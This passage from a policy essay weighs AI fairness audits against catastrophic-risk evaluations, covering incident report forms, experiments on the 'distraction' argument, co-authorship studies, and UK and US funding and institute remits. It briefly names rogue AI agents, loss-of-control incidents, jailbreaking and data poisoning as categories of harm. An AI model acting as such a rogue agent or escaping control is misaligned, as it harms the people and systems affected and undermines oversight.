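where 1 stands for discrimination and 2 for security. Suppose there are 900 cases of discrimination, of which 2% become public, and 100 security incidents, of which a third do. The record would contain 18 cases of discrimination and about 33 security incidents. Discrimination would make up 35% of the record and 90% of the real total. The 900, the 100 and the 2% are invented, and nobody knows the real values. That is a good reason not to divide an auditing budget according to the shares in an incident database.

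Mandatory reports won't fix the public record soon. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, according to CalMatters (2025), and Illinois will publish anonymized totals starting in 2029. Officials will be able to compare individual cases, but outside researchers won't be able to reclassify them. The lawsuit against OpenAI may also discourage voluntary disclosure, as fear of discrimination suits seems to have kept some of New York's bias audits off employers' websites. A company runs little risk by staying silent about a near miss if no law requires a report and no outsider noticed.

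### A report form for both

Much of a report could be the same for either kind of incident. Illinois asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally. A report under the Code of Practice covers more, including the affected group, the chain of events, the model involved, the root cause and the company's response. A vendor could provide this information about a biased hiring tool, except that it often couldn't give a single date because discrimination often happens over a period.

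The form would need different entries where the evidence differs:

| Question | Discrimination | Misuse or loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| When did it happen? | The period covered by the statistics | The start and end of the event, and when the company noticed |
| Who or what did it affect? | The groups compared, the number of applicants and selection rate in each, and how many people's group is unknown | The people, accounts and computer systems affected |
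| How was the system set up? | The employer's cutoff and settings | The tools and permissions available, and which safeguards were off |
| What would show that it is over? | New selection rates after the fix | Evidence that the company has closed the route and replaced stolen credentials |
| What should stay confidential? | Applicants' personal data | Working attack methods and dangerous technical details |

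The Code of Practice already has a field for developers to report patterns that may be connected to a serious incident, including individual or aggregate data on near misses. An employer could use a similar field to report selection rates that are getting worse but are not yet clearly unlawful.

A shared form still needs a separate trigger for each kind of report. For misuse or loss of control, a company could report any unauthorized access to an outside system, whether or not anyone was hurt, and send less serious near misses to a confidential register. NASA has run such a register for pilots since 1976. Waiting for an event makes little sense for discrimination, so employers could file their selection rates on a fixed schedule, with an extra report when the gap between groups passes a level the regulator has set in advance.

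## Surveys, publication data and budgets: where the two agendas compete

A regulator that received reports of both discrimination and rogue AI agents would have to decide how many staff should read each kind. Some critics think fairness already loses out in such decisions because catastrophic risk gets so much attention. They could be right about some resources and wrong about others, since people can worry about both dangers at once but a government can't spend the same money twice. Public attention therefore needs to be considered separately from research effort, from money and skilled staff, and from the subjects governments assign to public bodies.

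### The argument that catastrophe distracts from present harm

Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in Scientific American in 2023 that people should focus on the real harm AI causes and not on "end-of-humanity hype". A Nature editorial the same year was headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Roytburg and Miller summarize the reasoning in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*: talent, funding and attention are limited, so devoting them to unlikely disasters leaves less for harms that already fall mostly on marginalized groups. On this view, those groups must wait for justice until someone has dealt with the speculative risks.

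According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns about AI exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. For each alleged effect of such talk, a critic has to show that the effect is real, that the talk caused it and that it reduced work on present harms. One alleged effect is the surge of hype and investment in AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction. The paper still accepts that technology executives can distract from present harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves. It also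 accepts that talk of extinction could distract if it is very abstract, concerns only systems that don't exist yet and explicitly plays down current harms.

Dangerous-capability evaluations don't fit that description well, since they test models that already exist. If they take something from fairness audits, it is more likely to be engineers, money or a place on an agency's agenda than public concern.

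### Three experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract the public from those harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

In each experiment, some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years and how large its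 impact would be.

The table shows how much the existential headlines changed these ratings. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, so "significant" here means significant after adjusting for that number.

| Rating | First test | June 2024 test |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28, significant (February) | +0.25, significant |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1 to 5 | +0.18, significant (February) | +0.12, not significant |
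| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | +0.36, not significant (May) | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | −0.42, borderline (May) | +0.11, not significant |

Reading the headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but it did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harm. In the June test, people in every group still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

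Only the drop of 0.42 in May favors the distraction argument, and its adjusted P value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The larger June test didn't reproduce it. The 95% interval for June, calculated from the published figures, runs from about −0.2 to +0.4. That is hard to reconcile with a drop of 0.42, but a small drop is still possible.

Participants rated each kind of harm separately, so they could give both a nine out of ten, whereas a budget committee has to divide limited money between them. Participants also read five headlines once and answered right away, but critics are worried about years of coverage. And the immediate harms included misinformation and job losses as well as bias, so the averages could hide a fall in concern about bias alone. Hoes worded the finding cautiously in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks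 was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

### Legislators, experts and campaigners

The experiments can't show how legislators or funders respond. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of risks, likewise says that the result counts against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

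An LSE blog article (2024) describes an experiment on US state legislators' engagement with AI policy. Arguments about ethical harm engaged them as much as arguments about economic competitiveness did, regardless of party. Neither argument was about catastrophe, so we still don't know whether a briefing on biological weapons would make a legislator less likely to read one on hiring tools. The agreement between parties may not have lasted. Schiff, who studied AI policy using survey data from 129 legislators in 44 states, observes that early policymaking seemed bipartisan but that later developments put this in question.

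Experts' priorities differ from the public's. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments were most concerned about ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 risks worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by centralization of power, disinformation, loss of a shared sense of reality, and dangerous capabilities. Discrimination was not among the top five. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the leading risk got only about twice that share. A government that relied on experts like these would probably give fairness less priority than its voters would, even if no voter had been distracted.

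People who campaign on catastrophic risk also have a reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for advocacy groups, conclude that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public action. Concern rises more in response to messages about jobs, relationships or mental health. That list does not include bias, so fairness auditors may gain little from such campaigns.

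### Two research fields with few shared authors

If catastrophic-risk research drew people away from fairness research, we might expect authors to move between the fields. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship, starting with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They filtered these by keyword and then with a language model, keeping those on AI safety or AI ethics. "Ethics" here includes fairness, accountability and transparency, and "safety" covers much more than dangerous capabilities. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both.

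In 83.1% of collaborations, both authors belonged to the same field. Roytburg and Miller's separate figures for each field imply that of every 100 collaborations, about 47 were between two safety researchers, 36 were between two ethics researchers and 17 were between one of each. If the same people had chosen partners without regard to field, about 49 would have been mixed.

The divide is real but may be less sharp than it appears from these numbers. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both fields. The published percentages are consistent with each other only if the authors who had used both were each assigned to one field or left out of the calculation.

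Roytburg and Miller also describe the links between the fields as fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths from one field to the other. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people who collaborate a lot, whatever their subject.

A lack of shared authors doesn't mean that one field is taking resources from the other. Together, the two fields published 510 papers in 2020 and 1,871 in 2024, and they produced almost equal numbers over the whole period. Because the fields have separate researchers, a new safety project will mostly recruit people who were not doing fairness work. The fields are more likely to compete for newcomers. A doctoral student who might have studied biased lending can choose to study deception in language models, and publication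 counts don't measure how often this happens.

### Problems the two fields share

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the topics studied in AI ethics and AI safety. They collected 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, mostly from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. They explored the titles and abstracts with text-mining software, then listed the risks and remedies in each field. One of them assigned each paper up to three categories from these lists. They counted a topic as shared if papers from one field often fitted a category from the other.

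They found seven shared kinds of risk:

| Shared problem | Typical concern in ethics papers | Typical concern in safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of explanations | People can't understand or act on a decision about them | Developers can't understand, monitor or control the model |
| Wrongly specified requirements | Misunderstandings between people and AI, and biases that emerge in use | Designers don't know how the system works or should work |
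| Weak benchmarks and poor reproducibility | Fair outcomes | Robustness, misuse and uncontrolled capabilities |
| Inadequate governance | Who is liable | Whether the system stays technically reliable |
| Lack of data transparency | Where the data came from, and whether it is illegal or abusive | What the model memorizes and learns to do |
| Data that changes over time | The system becomes less fair | The system performs worse |
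| Malicious use | Jailbreaking, data poisoning and unethical commands | Jailbreaking and data poisoning |

Five kinds of remedy also overlapped: learning people's values and preferences, resisting attacks and misuse, mathematical foundations, better interaction between people and AI, and methods for explaining or interpreting models. Karvonen and Marks, for example, used an interpretability method to reduce bias in résumé screening.

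Some methods are mostly confined to one field. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers monitor models' written reasoning, which the ethics papers don't investigate.

Abstracts in the two fields have become more alike over time, mainly because safety papers have become more like ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may account for part of this by making all scientific prose more uniform. The comparison is uneven, since the ethics papers all come from two conferences, while the safety papers come from dozens of research groups and were not necessarily peer reviewed. It also covers only subject matter, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave open how far funding sources drive the conflict between the fields.

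### Budgets and grants

The clearest figures come from the UK, where the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has paid for both kinds of work. DSIT (2025) planned to spend £66 million on the AI Security Institute in 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30. DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025) describes a grant program launched in 2023 that gave just over £465,000 to four projects on bias.

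| Program | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million a year | A whole institute, including staff |
| The institute's Challenge Fund | £5 million, with up to £200,000 per project | Outside research on misuse and on protecting critical systems |
| UK Fairness Innovation Challenge | Over £465,000, ended March 2025 | Four projects on bias |
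| UK AI Biosecurity Lab | Up to £300 million from government and companies, announced October 2026 | Using AI to protect against biological threats |
| US NIST, AI research and measurement | $55 million in fiscal 2026 | Many kinds of AI measurement, including $10 million for its AI center |
| NIST's AI center, requested budget | $28 million for fiscal 2027, up from $11 million | Tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and of Chinese models |

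The institute's budget for 2025/26 is about 140 times the fairness grants, but that compares a whole organization with a small grant program. It also leaves out other public spending on fairness, such as the work of the UK's data protection and equality regulators, and whatever employers pay for bias audits. It is more reasonable to compare the fairness grants with another set of grants, the Challenge Fund. The UK government announced £5 million for it, about 11 times the fairness grants, but the fund covers AI security research in general, not just capability evaluations.

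The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) gives a much larger figure, but the lab is meant to improve defenses, and up to £200 million of the total comes as resources from OpenAI and Anthropic. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) adds up the sums listed in the wider package the government announced that day and finds that four security programs account for £415 million of the £621 million.

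A basic bias audit needs far less computing than a capability evaluation, so a smaller budget for fairness isn't by itself a sign of neglect. One of the four UK projects had language models rank almost identical résumés, 200 times for each of four jobs. A single model could favor women for a human resources job and men for a software engineering job, which an audit that averaged across jobs might miss. The team turned its work into a free testing tool. All four projects found some bias. But small grants will not give organizations the data on race, sex and other characteristics that they need to detect bias and, according to DSIT, struggle to get.

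In the US, one agency, the standards institute NIST, pays for much of the measurement work relevant to both agendas. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) lists the $55 million that Congress approved for AI research and measurement at NIST, but does not separate fairness from other subjects. NIST's plans for the following year could create competition. In *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), the AI center gets an extra $17 million while the agency's laboratory programs as a whole lose $115 million. NIST planned to protect AI in general, so the cuts need not fall on fairness research, but anyone there who wanted to start a project on bias would be requesting money from a shrinking total.

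Figures on staff are harder to compare, because few organizations report how many people work on each kind of test. Biologists and employment lawyers don't compete for the same jobs, but machine-learning engineers could work on either kind of test, and frontier evaluators already rely on a small number of them. An engineer who spends a year building long hacking tasks has no time to adapt the same software for fairness tests that use paired job applications.

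### How the UK institute dropped bias

The UK's AI Safety Institute originally had a mandate to cover both agendas. When Rishi Sunak's government set it up in 2023, he said it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* stated that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In the same release, Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. Bias may have been a small part of its work, but Fortune (2025)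 noted that the institute had previously focused partly on bias and misinformation. The new policy therefore closed off work that the institute could have expanded.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee in *Letter AI Security Institute* that his department was dealing with bias in other ways, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge and the department's work on AI assurance. The Challenge ended the following month.

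Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent it was unclear whether the government still had a plan to address these harms. AI Now (2025), a research institute critical of the technology industry, saw the change as a turn toward defense and national security.

The institute continued to work on present harms. It gained a team on criminal misuse, whose subjects include AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and its new focus also included fraud. Ministers were choosing crime and national security over discrimination, whereas the distraction argument is about future catastrophes displacing present harms.

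### How US federal policy redefined bias

The US institute also changed its name in 2025, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

Federal policy on bias has shifted toward political bias. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the July 2025 order on government AI as a ban on models with "ideological biases or social agendas". An official could enforce that order by checking whether a chatbot favors one party's views, without calculating a selection rate. A developer who adjusted a model to close a racial gap in hiring might even worry that an official would call the adjustment a social agenda. Federal money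 spent on bias may therefore do nothing for fairness audits.

The center that tests for severe risks has had political trouble too. PBS News reports that its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) adds that the "tiny" division has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. A larger budget would not make up for that if outsiders can't see the results.

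### Displacement or political choice

Competition is most plausible inside public bodies, where both agendas depend on the same limited number of engineers and one list of priorities. When ministers narrowed the UK institute's remit, fairness researchers lost a possible partner with a large computing budget and early access to frontier models, which a £465,000 grant program could not replace. The institute's reputation may also have made the cut easier, because ministers could drop bias from its remit and still point to serious work on the risks of AI. The two agendas may also compete at developers, where stereotypes now take up a few pages of system cards that run to hundreds, and in legislatures that can pass only a few AI bills a year.

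It is much harder to show that catastrophic-risk work caused the losses. The UK did not need the Fairness Innovation Challenge's money for its institute, since the whole challenge cost about 0.7% of the institute's budget for one year. The US Justice Department based its case against disparate impact on the Constitution, not on a need to free up staff to test for biological weapons risk. The employee who told Reuel and colleagues that their company played down bias blamed the political climate. Ending all capability evaluations would give these officials and companies no new reason to support fairness audits.

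Some safety resources also go to fairness work. For example, Open Philanthropy supported Karvonen's work on biased résumé screening. DSIT funded both kinds of work from separate budgets for more than a year, until the fairness grants ended.

Political choices therefore seem to explain most of what fairness work has lost in these two countries. Catastrophic-risk work probably made some of those choices easier, but there is little sign that it prompted them.

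Competition could still develop without anyone deciding to cut fairness work. The Code of Practice always requires developers to assess four risks, and discrimination isn't one of them. If the EU's AI Office writes its evaluation contracts around those four, it will hire biologists and security specialists, and nobody will have the job of comparing how the models treat different groups.
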